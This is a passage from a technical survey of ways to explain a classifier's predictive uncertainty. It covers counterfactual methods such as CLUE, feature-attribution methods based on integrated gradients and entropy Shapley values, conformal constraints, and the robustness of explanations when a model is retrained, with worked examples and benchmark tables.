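$$\frac{(\theta - 3)^2 + (\theta + 3)^2}{2} = \theta^2 + 9 .$$

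The minimum is at $\theta = 0$, so the best single shift leaves every example unchanged. If we split the uncertain examples into two groups, shifting one by 3 and the other by −3 solves the problem exactly. Ley and colleagues describe this weakness and suggest either clustering the uncertain examples first or replacing the shift with a more flexible function.

Something similar happened in early trials on Synbols, a dataset of computer-generated images of characters. Some images had black backgrounds and others white, so the backgrounds cancelled out in the averages and the difference-of-means baselines gave almost incoherent pictures. GLAM-CLUE starts its search for $\theta$ from the difference of means in latent space, so it would probably need clustering on such data too. Even the Synbols images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Ley and colleagues leave larger and more complex images, such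 as photographs of faces, to future work, and expect that these may need a different measure of distance.

The method also needs the input's class to choose a shift, but the class of an uncertain input is in doubt. One can apply the shifts for the few most probable classes and use the BNN to select the best result. For the digit between a 7 and a 9, it would make sense to show the results for both classes, because a single explanation hides the alternatives.

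A fixed-length shift is also a limitation, because it moves a slightly uncertain 4 as far as a very uncertain one. In *GLOBE-CE*, a method for changing a model's decisions, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) keep one direction for the whole group but move each input only as far as necessary. If three inputs need to move 1, 2 and 6 units, a fixed shift must be 6 units long to work for all of them, while the adjustable shifts average 3. They criticise earlier translation methods, including GLAM-CLUE, for lacking this scaling and for aiming at training data instead of the model's decision boundary. The same approach could reduce uncertainty by moving each input along $\theta$ until its entropy falls below the rejection threshold. This would take a few BNN evaluations per input, still far fewer than a search.

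More recent work on fast counterfactuals gives up the shared direction altogether. Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, train a neural network that takes an input and a target class $y'$ and produces a counterfactual $x'$ in one pass. The main term in its training objective, which they maximise, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\ln p(y' \mid x', w)\big],$$

an average over many plausible sets of weights $w$, so that the counterfactual should remain valid if someone retrains the model. They test it on tabular data and always aim for a change of class. But the average can approach its maximum of zero only if nearly all the sampled networks are confident of $y'$, and then the predictive entropy is low too. If the target were the class that the model already favours, the same training might produce a fast version of CLUE that adapts to each input. Users would lose the simple summary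 of a whole class that a single shift provides, which is why Ley and colleagues had kept to translations.

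## Attributing uncertainty to features instead, 2022 to 2026

An uncertainty attribution leaves the input unchanged and scores each feature by how much it contributes to the model's uncertainty. For a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the user gets a map of scores over the pixels instead of a clearer digit. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as the predominant way of explaining uncertainty. Sensitivity analysis was an early form, and most later methods adapt tools that explain predictions, such as SHAP and integrated gradients.

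### Scoring the entropy instead of a class

Antorán and colleagues objected that LIME and SHAP need a chosen class and cannot identify features missing from the input. The version of SHAP they tested compares the input with a reference, which for MNIST is an all-black image, and gives nonzero scores only where the two differ. In the gap at the top of an open 9, both images are black, so the gap always scores zero. Antorán and colleagues visually compared both methods with CLUE on ten uncertain digits and left a quantitative comparison to future work.

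Attribution methods can easily avoid choosing a class by explaining the entropy itself, which is a single number that depends on all the class probabilities. Perez and colleagues did this with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The objection about missing features is more serious, but whether it applies depends on the reference image. If the reference is a similar digit with the gap closed, the two images differ at the gap, so the gap can get a score.

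### Integrating the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a reference $x^0$ to the original input $x$ and adds up each feature's effect on the entropy along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores $a_i$ sum to $H(x) - H(x^0)$, so if the model is certain about the reference, they account for all of the original input's entropy, a property called completeness.

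Scoring features along a path solves two problems of sensitivity analysis. In the one-feature logistic model, the gradient is zero at the entropy peak, but a path from $x = 5$ to $x = 0$ gives the feature a score of $0.693 - 0.040 = 0.653$ nats. In the model that depends on the product of two features, changing either feature alone from (0, 0) does not affect the entropy, but a path from (2, 2) to (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 0.30 nats.

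Suppose a pixel in the gap of the open 9 is 0 in the original and 1 in the reference, so the difference $x_i - x_i^0$ is −1. Adding ink there lowers the entropy, so the average slope is also negative and the product is positive. The pixel gets a positive score because its missing ink adds to the uncertainty.

Perez and colleagues find a suitable reference by searching the latent space of a VAE. They minimise

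$$d\big(g(z), x\big) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2 - \lambda \ln f_{\hat c}\big(g(z)\big),$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $m$ is the number of latent dimensions and $f_{\hat c}$ is the probability of the class that the model already favours. With a large $\lambda$, the last term pushes this probability close to one. The middle term keeps the code near the centre of the latent space, where decoded images should be realistic. CLUE's main experiments used neither term.

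They also replace the straight line between the two images, because a blend of two photographs may look like neither and the gradients there can be noisy. Their path is a straight line between the two latent codes, which the decoder turns into a sequence of realistic images. With $x(\alpha)$ for the image at point $\alpha$ on the path, the score becomes

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

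The path ends at the VAE's reconstruction of the original input, so the method extends it to the original with a short straight line in pixel space. A reconstruction error therefore contributes to the scores only to the extent that it affects the entropy, whereas its contribution to CLUE's difference map depends on its size.

However, this reference again depends on a choice of class. If the model gives a digit a 51% chance of being a 7 and a 49% chance of being a 9, the reference is a clear 7, and the scores show what keeps the digit from looking like a clear 7. Starting from a clear 9 could give a very different map, although the scores in each map would add up to the same entropy.

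### What happens when the highest-scoring pixels are blurred

To compare methods, Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels that each method scored as contributing most to the uncertainty, and measured how far the entropy fell. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and three classifiers that detect smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes in celebrity photographs. The table gives the percentage of entropy removed. The 1% and 5% levels are percentages of the image's information content, which they estimated from compressed file size, not of its pixels.

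| Source of the scores | MNIST, 1% | Fashion, 1% | Smiles, 5% | Eyebrows, 5% | Eye bags, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CLUE difference map | 26.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients from a plain background | 46.9 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Integrated gradients from a counterfactual | 75.1 | 21.7 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 15.3 |
| Latent path from a counterfactual | 74.7 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 24.3 | 17.3 |

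CLUE's maps did much worse than either method that starts from a counterfactual. The latent path made little difference on small grey images, where the counterfactual is so close to the original that a straight line between them stays realistic. It helped a lot with smiles but only slightly with eyebrows and eye bags.

These results are stronger evidence against the difference map than against the counterfactual. Replacing the plain background with a counterfactual raised the MNIST figure for integrated gradients from 46.9% to 75.1%, and the figure for SHAP from 11.9% to 51.5%. The counterfactual evidently contains useful information about the uncertainty, but the difference map uses it badly because it ranks pixels by how much they changed. Suppose one pixel changes by 0.9 where the entropy has an average slope of 0.01, and another changes by 0.2 where the slope is 1. The difference map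 ranks the first pixel far above the second, although the first accounts for only 0.009 nats and the second for 0.2. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Perez and colleagues' counterfactuals are not CLUEs. A difference map made from their own counterfactuals would have separated the effect of the attribution method from that of the counterfactual.

The test probably also underrates explanations that add something to the image, although this is an inference from how blurring works, not a reported result. Blurring can smear out a stray stroke, but it turns black pixels grey at most, so it can't draw a missing stroke. If a digit is ambiguous only because of a gap, blurring the gap will remove little entropy, even when the map marks it correctly. Copying the highest-scoring pixels from the counterfactual into the original would test such maps more fairly. The same problem affects path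 integrals that start from a counterfactual, so it probably doesn't explain all of CLUE's deficit.

Perez and colleagues used the smallest amount of blur that made fully blurred images as uncertain as possible, and found that heavier blurring gave every method worse results. Their own method was not very sensitive to the VAE, although it removed 47.4% of the entropy on MNIST at the 1% level with 4 latent dimensions and 74.3% with 32. Larger latent spaces made almost no further difference. They attribute this low sensitivity to the term that keeps codes near the centre.

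### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values avoid the need for a path. One adds the features in a random order and records how much each changes some quantity $v$ when it joins. A feature's score is its average change over all $d!$ orders of the $d$ features:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{earlier features and } j) - v(\text{earlier features})\big].$$

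Ordinary SHAP uses the expected prediction for $v$, while Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use entropy in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. In their experiments, $v(S)$ is the average entropy when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others vary as they do in the data. The scores sum to the entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy over all inputs. These scores explain why the model is more or less certain than usual, whereas Perez and colleagues' scores explain why it is less than fully certain.

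One example has two features, $X$ and $Z$, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian outcome with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Ordinary SHAP gives $Z$ a score of zero because the mean does not depend on it. The entropy of this Gaussian is $\ln Z$ plus a constant, and $\ln Z$ averages −1, so the entropy version gives $Z$ a score of $\ln Z + 1$ and gives $X$ zero. For $Z = 0.9$ the score is 0.89 nats, and for $Z = 0.1$ it is −1.30. Negative scores therefore identify features that make the model more certain than usual, which CLUE is not designed to find.

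We can leave a feature out by forgetting it or by averaging the entropy over its values, and the two methods can give different scores. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model is certain of one class for 0 and of the other for 1. If we forget the feature, both classes are equally likely and the entropy is 0.693 nats, so learning the feature gets a score of −0.693. If we average, the score is zero because the entropy is zero for both values. Watson and colleagues study both methods but use averaging in their experiments, because forgetting requires a separate predictive distribution for every subset of features.

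They checked the scores on data where they knew the answer. In one test, the mean of the outcome depended on five features and its noise on five others. The entropy scores clustered around zero for the features that affected only the mean. In another test, they added noise to a single feature in the test sets of four medical and sensor datasets, and that feature received large positive or negative scores. The method works with any model that estimates its uncertainty, while CLUE needs gradients. But with 40 features, each exact Shapley value requires a comparison for over 500 billion subsets, so in practice one has to sample the subsets.

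A single entropy is not enough when the model predicts several related quantities, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) defines feature scores for the entropy of each output alone, of each output given the earlier ones, and of all outputs jointly. A feature's joint score is the sum of its scores for each output given the earlier ones.

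Suppose both temperatures have a variance of 1 whatever the features are, but one feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.9. The entropy of each output alone does not change, so the feature scores zero on both. The joint entropy changes by

$$\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.9^2) = -0.83 \text{ nats},$$

all of which belongs to the second output given the first. Lower joint entropy need not help the user, though. With electricity demand in place of temperature, the variance of the two-hour total would rise from 2 to 3.8, and someone planning for the total would face more uncertainty.

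Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, attribute the width of a prediction interval to features, instead of attributing entropy. They use conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out data and sets the interval wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To leave out a feature, they train a new model without it, so the scores show how much each feature helps narrow the interval across retrained models rather than explaining one fixed model. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ models, which is over a million for 20 features. Sampling $m$ feature orders reduces this to at most $m \times d$.

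Il Idrissi and colleagues also question the usual way of dividing joint effects between features. Suppose feature A alone narrows an interval by 3 units, B alone by 1, and both together by 8. The pair's extra contribution is 4. Shapley values divide it equally, giving A 5 and B 3. Proportional Shapley values divide it in the ratio 3 to 1, giving A 6 and B 2. They recommend computing both and looking more closely at cases where the two methods rank the features differently. The simplest conformal intervals have the same width for every input, so scores based on their width cannot explain why one prediction is less certain than another.

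### Finding known sources of noise

*Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler method for regression. It adds a variance output to a neural network, fine-tunes the network, and applies an ordinary explanation method such as SHAP to that output. This requires neither a BNN nor a generative model.

They tested it by adding five noise features to real datasets and making the noise in the outcome depend on them. They also built synthetic data in which 70 features affected only the mean of the outcome and 5 affected only the noise. The table shows, for the simpler of their two noise models, the average share of the five noise features that each method ranked in its top five. "Entropy Shapley" is their adaptation of Watson and colleagues' method, with decision trees instead of a neural network.

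| Method | Red wine | Aircraft control | Law students | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the variance output | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Entropy Shapley | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| CLUE difference map | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

On the synthetic data, picking five of the 75 features at random would score 0.07 on average, so CLUE did no better than chance.

These averages cover the whole test set, but CLUE's workflow applies only to uncertain inputs. When Iversen and colleagues averaged CLUE's scores over the 200 most uncertain inputs, four of the five noise features ranked highest, but none did when they averaged over 200 random inputs. If the model is already certain about an input, the search has little uncertainty to reduce, so the difference map may consist mostly of reconstruction error.

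The synthetic data are also unusually hard for a VAE because all 75 features are independent, so the VAE cannot compress them without losing information. Real data usually have more structure, and CLUE did better on the wine and aircraft data than on the synthetic data, but SHAP on the variance output was still clearly ahead. This is good evidence for preferring SHAP on the variance output when the aim is to rank sources of noise, though the test does not measure whether a CLUE shows how to change them.

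An attribution score can also help an expert notice what information the dataset lacks. Wang and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whom a model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Their method attributed 0.48 of this to the feature "smoker", which was recorded only as "yes". An oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much he smoked. A CLUE could have changed "yes" to "no" but could not have added a feature for the number of cigarettes, although seeing "smoker" change might have prompted the same comment.

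Their scores add up exactly because of how they define uncertainty. An autoencoder that shares its encoder with the classifier reconstructs the input, and the uncertainty is

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j - \hat x_j\rvert ,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the reconstructed value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of importance for the prediction. Each term is one feature's score. This takes 0.002 seconds per input, but it measures how unusual the important features are, which is not the same as predictive entropy. An input can be entirely typical, and easy to reconstruct, and still lie where two classes overlap. Its reconstruction error would then be low although its aleatoric uncertainty was high.

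To test the scores, Wang and colleagues removed features with high uncertainty from the colorectal cancer data and retrained the classifier. It generally performed better than when they chose the features to remove by reconstruction error alone. They did not compare their scores with CLUEs in this test.

### Measures that disagree about the best attribution

Schiller and colleagues compared attribution methods on eight measures. They used the red wine and MNIST datasets, with 100 test inputs in each of five training runs. All the methods follow the approach of Bley and colleagues, which explains the prediction of each network in an ensemble and scores a feature by how much its contribution varies between networks.

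This comparison uses only the variance of each feature's contribution, which can overstate uncertainty. Suppose one network attributes +3 to the first feature and −3 to the second, and another does the reverse. Their predictions are identical, so the predictive variance is zero, but each feature gets a score of 9. The full covariance matrix also contains two entries of −9, which cancel these scores.

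The table shows two of the methods on the wine data.

| Measure | Better if | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between repeated runs | high | 0.967 | 0.005 |
| Cosine similarity between repeated runs | high | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Relative change in scores after a small input change | low | 25.9 | 4.5 |
| Entropy of the scores (spread over features) | low | 1.70 | 2.38 |
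| Remaining uncertainty as top features are replaced | low | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Rise in rank of a feature given an extreme value | high | 0.72 | −0.50 |

SHAP looks highly repeatable by cosine similarity but completely unrepeatable by rank correlation, probably because it spread its scores almost evenly across the features. The entropy of the scores was close to the maximum for 11 features, $\ln 11 = 2.40$. Nearly even scores point in about the same direction every time, which gives a high cosine similarity, but tiny random differences decide their order. They also change little when the input does, which helps explain why SHAP did best on stability even though its scores showed almost nothing about which feature mattered.

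Two of the eight measures test whether the scores reflect added uncertainty, one by making a feature abnormal and the other by comparing the scores with a mathematical approximation. The two measures should broadly agree, but their correlation was close to zero. On MNIST, patches of inverted pixels should have risen in rank, but they fell under every method. Either all the methods failed or the measure is unsuitable for images, and the experiment does not show which.

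Blurring tests, such as the one by Perez and colleagues, measure only whether the scores reflect the model's own uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. They did not test CLUE or latent-path scores, so nobody yet knows how those compare on the other measures.

### Attributing a language model's uncertainty

Language models make attribution harder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, points out that one must first decide what counts as the prediction, since the output is a sequence, and what counts as a feature, which could be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Path integrals also require a great deal of computation for large models, because every step needs a pass through the network. Perez and colleagues used 50 steps for each small grey image and 25 for each photograph.

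*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) proposes scoring the passages of a prompt so that the scores add up to the uncertainty caused by the prompt's ambiguity. A user could then see which part of a request to clarify. Unlike a CLUE, the scores do not supply a clearer wording.

Sun and colleagues explain a fact-checking model's uncertainty in words, using a method that is also called CLUE. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and its uncertainty is the entropy over three verdicts: supported, refuted or neutral. The method uses the model's attention to find pairs of passages that matter for the verdict, and a second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then writes its explanation from the three most important pairs. One variant also directs the first model's attention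 to these passages while it writes.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input, then measuring how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the entropy most. With a plain prompt, the correlation between entropy change and mention was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, between −0.03 and −0.13. Supplying the pairs of passages raised it to at most 0.089, and directing attention as well raised it to 0.102 in the same setting.

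This is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The explanations also left out much of what the method had found. Those from the best-performing model included 44% of the pairs it was given, and 20% of the pairs in them were not in its input.

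## What lowering aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty asks of an input

CLUE's main experiments lower total predictive entropy, but a search can also target the aleatoric or epistemic part alone. Aleatoric entropy is high where the networks predict a mixture of classes, so lowering it moves the input away from regions where the classes overlap. Epistemic entropy is high where the networks disagree, usually because there is little training data nearby, so lowering it tends to move the input towards the data.

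### A search that lowers only one part

Suppose a lender has an ensemble of two networks that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The features are a payment-record score $x_1$ and income from abroad $x_2$, and nearly everyone in the training data has an $x_2$ close to zero. Both networks have learned that a better payment record makes repayment more likely. With almost no data on foreign income, one has learned that it helps and the other that it hurts:

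$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_1+x_2)}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_1-x_2)}} .$$

The table gives their predictions for an applicant at (0, 1) and for three altered copies, with entropies in nats.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Predictions | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the original | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.582 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| (0, 5) | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
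| (0, 0) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (5, 0) | 0.993 and 0.993 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |

A search that lowers only the aleatoric part increases the foreign income, which takes the applicant further from the training data. At (0, 5), the networks predict opposite outcomes, each with near certainty. A search that lowers only the epistemic part removes the foreign income, and each network then gives the two outcomes about equal probability. Neither search makes the ensemble's prediction more certain, which is a reason to at least check the total uncertainty when targeting one part. Lowering the total from a point slightly to the right of the original improves the payment record and reduces the foreign income, which moves the input away from the overlap and towards the data.

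As the half-moons BNN showed, low epistemic entropy does not prove that there are data nearby. At (20, 1), both networks are almost certain of repayment, even if nobody in the training data had a payment record close to that good. Sokol and colleagues note that linear models become more confident with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not the training data included points there. Models from a more flexible class could usually disagree more.

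### Explaining a case and giving advice about it

One objection is that a counterfactual changes only a copy of the input, so the model remains exactly as uncertain about the original. Editing an existing value adds neither the data needed to reduce epistemic uncertainty nor a new feature, which Sokol and colleagues note might reduce aleatoric uncertainty by separating classes that overlap. Adding a feature may also raise epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more features needs more data.

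The best reply is that the edit suggests what to measure again or what data to collect. Suppose a stroke-prediction model is uncertain about a 45-year-old with a recorded systolic blood pressure of 210. A CLUE lowers the reading to 130, and the model becomes confident that the patient will not have a stroke. This gives the doctor a reason to measure the blood pressure again. If the first reading was wrong, the corrected record is a new input, and the model's uncertainty about this patient may actually fall. If the reading was right, the hospital could look for more records of young patients with very high blood pressure, or add a test that distinguishes those who go on to have strokes.

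The CLUE explains the model's uncertainty and is not a recommendation to lower the patient's blood pressure. There are good medical reasons to lower it, but the model's uncertainty is not one of them. Another CLUE for the same patient might raise the age to 80 and make the model confident that a stroke will follow. That CLUE would explain the uncertainty equally well, even though it is clearly not a treatment.

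A CLUE also does not predict what more data would show. Suppose the lender in the first example collects hundreds of loans to people like the original applicant, and half of the loans default. Both networks would learn to predict 0.5. The epistemic entropy would fall from 0.111 to zero, but the aleatoric entropy would rise from 0.582 to 0.693, so the total would not change. The CLUE correctly identified foreign income as a source of epistemic uncertainty, but more data about it would not make the prediction more certain.

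Benchmarks often judge counterfactuals as recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 recourse methods. It ran CLUE on ordinary classifiers instead of BNNs, and scored it on whether it changed an unfavourable prediction. CLUE's own loss has no term for reaching a new class, so the benchmark's version presumably steered the search towards a new class. With a neural network, CLUE changed the prediction for everyone in a dataset of incomes and for 93% of people in a dataset of credit records.

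Among the methods that allow for dependence between features, CLUE and REVISE, a latent-space method by Joshi and colleagues, made the smallest changes by L1 distance, though only by small margins. They also changed the most features, which Pawelczyk and colleagues attributed to imprecise reconstruction by the decoder. On the credit data, an average of 9.4 of the 11 features failed a necessity test, in which the experimenters restored the original value and checked whether the new class remained. On the income data, CLUE changed an average of 1.3 of the three features that the benchmark treats as fixed (age, sex and race).

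These are serious faults in advice. In an explanation for a developer, changing age or sex can be useful, as with the COMPAS records. Even there, the unnecessary changes are a fault because they hide the ones that matter.

### Realistic counterfactuals without a generative model

CLUE uses a generative model to keep its search for low uncertainty realistic. One can also turn this around and use low uncertainty to keep an ordinary, class-changing counterfactual realistic. That is the idea of Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They want a counterfactual to be realistic, meaning likely under the training data for its new class, and unambiguous, so that a 9 changed into a 4 does not still look half like a 9. By Bayes' rule,

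$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\,p(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the counterfactual and $y'$ its target class. The classifier supplies the first factor. For the second, they use epistemic uncertainty as a stand-in, since it should be low where training data are plentiful. Low aleatoric uncertainty takes care of ambiguity.

Predictive entropy includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The method can minimise it without adding an entropy term to the usual counterfactual loss, because the cross-entropy for the target class provably has its minimum where the entropy is also zero, when that class has probability one. Before that point, a lower cross-entropy does not guarantee a lower entropy. If the target digit has a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.51 nats however the other 0.4 is distributed, but the entropy is 0.67 nats if one other digit has all of it and 1.55 if nine digits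 share it equally. The method therefore keeps changing the input until the ensemble's average probability for the target reaches 0.99. With ten classes, the entropy is then at most 0.08 nats.

The search adapts an adversarial attack that changes one feature at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input, averaged over the networks.
2. Pick the feature with the largest gradient and move it by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
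3. Stop if the average probability of the target has reached 0.99. Otherwise go back to step 1, leaving out any feature that has already moved its maximum number of times.

The published pseudocode has a plus sign in step 2, which would raise the cross-entropy. For digits, each step changes a pixel's value by 0.2, and each pixel can be changed at most five times. The user can lock features, such as the location of a house, which is harder in CLUE because the decoder regenerates every feature.

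When the networks' average probability for the target is 0.99, they can disagree only a little. Schut and colleagues used 50 networks for digits, and if even one gave the target less than 0.5, the average could not reach 0.99. The loss also discourages disagreement before the average gets that high, because it averages the networks' separate losses. Two networks that give the target 0.99 and 0.01 have the same average probability as two that both give it 0.5, but their average loss is 2.31 rather than 0.69.

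This helps only if the networks disagree about unrealistic inputs. Schut and colleagues tested this on breast tumour records. A single network was about as certain about random numbers as about real test records, while an ensemble of 50 networks, trained partly on adversarial examples, separated the two clearly. Adversarial training is therefore an important part of the method, but people who apply the method to an existing model may not be able to add this training.

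They compared their method with the original attack and with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) that uses an autoencoder to guide the search. To measure realism, they divided the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class. A ratio below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its original one. The figures below are averages over 100 test inputs and ten runs, and lower is better for both measures.

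| Dataset | Measure | Adversarial attack | Van Looveren and Klaise | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | realism ratio | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| | L1 distance | 14.4 | 47.7 | 38.3 |
| Breast tumours | realism ratio | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| | L1 distance | 1.23 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | realism ratio | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| | L1 distance | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

The method had the best realism ratio on every dataset, but its changes were about twice as large as those of the other methods on the two tabular datasets. The comparison on breast tumours is doubtful because Schut and colleagues could not reproduce the much better ratio that Van Looveren and Klaise had reported for their own method. That reported ratio is not significantly different from the 0.89 here. On MNIST, the ratio of 0.98 is only just below 1. The digits shown in the paper have the right strokes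 in the right places, but their edges are rougher than those of real handwriting because the search changes single pixels. Schut and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results.

Adding networks improved realism on MNIST up to about ten networks and made little difference after that. Adversarial training improved realism further but led to larger input changes.

As with AVCG, setting the target to the class the ensemble already favours would make the algorithm resemble CLUE without a VAE. Nobody seems to have compared the two on this task. With a weaker ensemble, the algorithm could produce noisy digits with low entropy, as the single gradient step did.

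Sokol and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate instead of leaving both to the cross-entropy. They start by maximising the probability of the target class, and express each further requirement as a constraint:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Plausible: close to the data | epistemic uncertainty near zero |
| Connected: well inside a region with data | average epistemic uncertainty near zero in a small ball around the counterfactual |
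| Discriminative: clearly in its new class | aleatoric uncertainty near zero |
| Robust: still valid if the model changes | average total uncertainty near zero in the same ball |

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty makes a failed counterfactual easier to interpret. If its uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, it lies in a region where labels are mixed, and if it is mostly epistemic, it lies where the position of the boundary is still unclear.

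Sokol and colleagues tested each constraint on nine tabular datasets. The constraints on epistemic uncertainty gave the most plausible counterfactuals, as intended. They also did somewhat better on discriminativeness than the constraint designed for it, possibly because of how discriminativeness was measured. The measure trains a nearest-neighbour classifier on just two points, the original and the counterfactual, and tests it on real examples near the original. Sokol and colleagues concede that a counterfactual close to the boundary can score well on this measure, though by definition it is not discriminative.

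In the comparison of complete methods, the version that relied only on uncertainty did poorly on plausibility, which the benchmark measures as distance to the nearest real example. Adding a distance penalty largely fixed this. Uncertainty therefore did not replace distance in practice, although the paper argues for building counterfactuals on uncertainty. CLUE, one of the four baselines, failed on some datasets to find any counterfactual that changed the class.

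### Conformal limits on uncertainty

The constraints above are only as reliable as the ensemble's estimates. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the model. For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of labels rather than an interval, again with a chosen chance, such as 90%, of containing the true label. If the set contains only one label, the prediction counts as certain. CONFEX searches for the closest input whose set contains only the target class. Because it minimizes distance under a hard limit on uncertainty, it avoids the jumps that a weighted sum can cause.

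The usual 90% guarantee is an average over new cases that resemble the held-out calibration data. It doesn't extend to counterfactuals, because an optimiser chooses them, possibly from regions with no real cases. A 90% guarantee for every possible input would be ideal, but with continuous features that is impossible without further assumptions. CONFEX provides a local guarantee instead. It divides the input space into small boxes and sets a separate certainty threshold in each, using only the calibration cases inside that box. If a candidate is too far from the centre of its box's data, its prediction set includes every label, which rules it out as a counterfactual.

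Bilkhoo and colleagues express the search as a mixed-integer linear programme, so a solver can find the closest valid answer. These are their results for neural networks on California house prices and German credit records. Higher plausibility is better.

| Method | Housing: distance | Housing: plausibility | Credit: distance | Credit: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest input in the target class | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
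| Schut's algorithm with one network | 1.71 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| CONFEX, one standard everywhere | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| CONFEX, local standards | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

The local standards made a large difference, though Bilkhoo and colleagues report results for the box size that gave the best plausibility, which favors their method. The poor result for Schut's algorithm is weak evidence about the original, because this version used a single network and the original's realism came from disagreement among the networks in an ensemble.

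Another limitation is that the guarantee covers all the cases in a box together, while CONFEX picks only from those with a single label. Suppose a box represents 100 cases, and 80 of them get a set with both labels, which always contains the true one. The other 20 get a single label, which is wrong for 10 of them. The sets then contain the true label for 90 of the 100 cases, as guaranteed, even though half of the single labels are wrong. Bilkhoo and colleagues tested something close to this by picking the nearest real test case with the desired single-label set. The true label was in the set about as often as guaranteed when the boxes were small, but not when they were large.

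Their solver will not scale well to very large networks, and the method needs calibration data that the model was not trained on. Within those limits, the method could also explain uncertainty. It would return the smallest input change that makes the current prediction certain by the conformal standard if that prediction were set as the target.

### When the model changes

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* describes why counterfactuals need to stay valid when a model is updated. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that an extra 10,000 in income would have been enough to get the loan. If the data shift and the bank updates its model, the applicant may earn the extra money and still be rejected. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces a growing body of work on this problem to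 early findings that standard counterfactuals are fragile even when two models differ only by randomness in training.

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) tested common combinations of models and counterfactual methods on synthetic and real tabular data. They added noise to the training data or used less of it. Small drops in accuracy led to large changes in the counterfactuals, both on average and for individual inputs.

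An explanation of uncertainty can change with no loss of accuracy. In the logistic model with one feature, $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the prediction reaches 95% at $x = 2.94$. If retraining lowers the coefficient on $x$ from 1 to 0.8, every prediction stays on the same side of 50%, so the accuracy is the same. The nearest input in the other class is also the same, but the prediction now reaches 95% at $x = 3.68$, so the nearest confident input is 25% further from the boundary. CLUE depends on how confident the model is, so errors in that confidence also affect its explanations.

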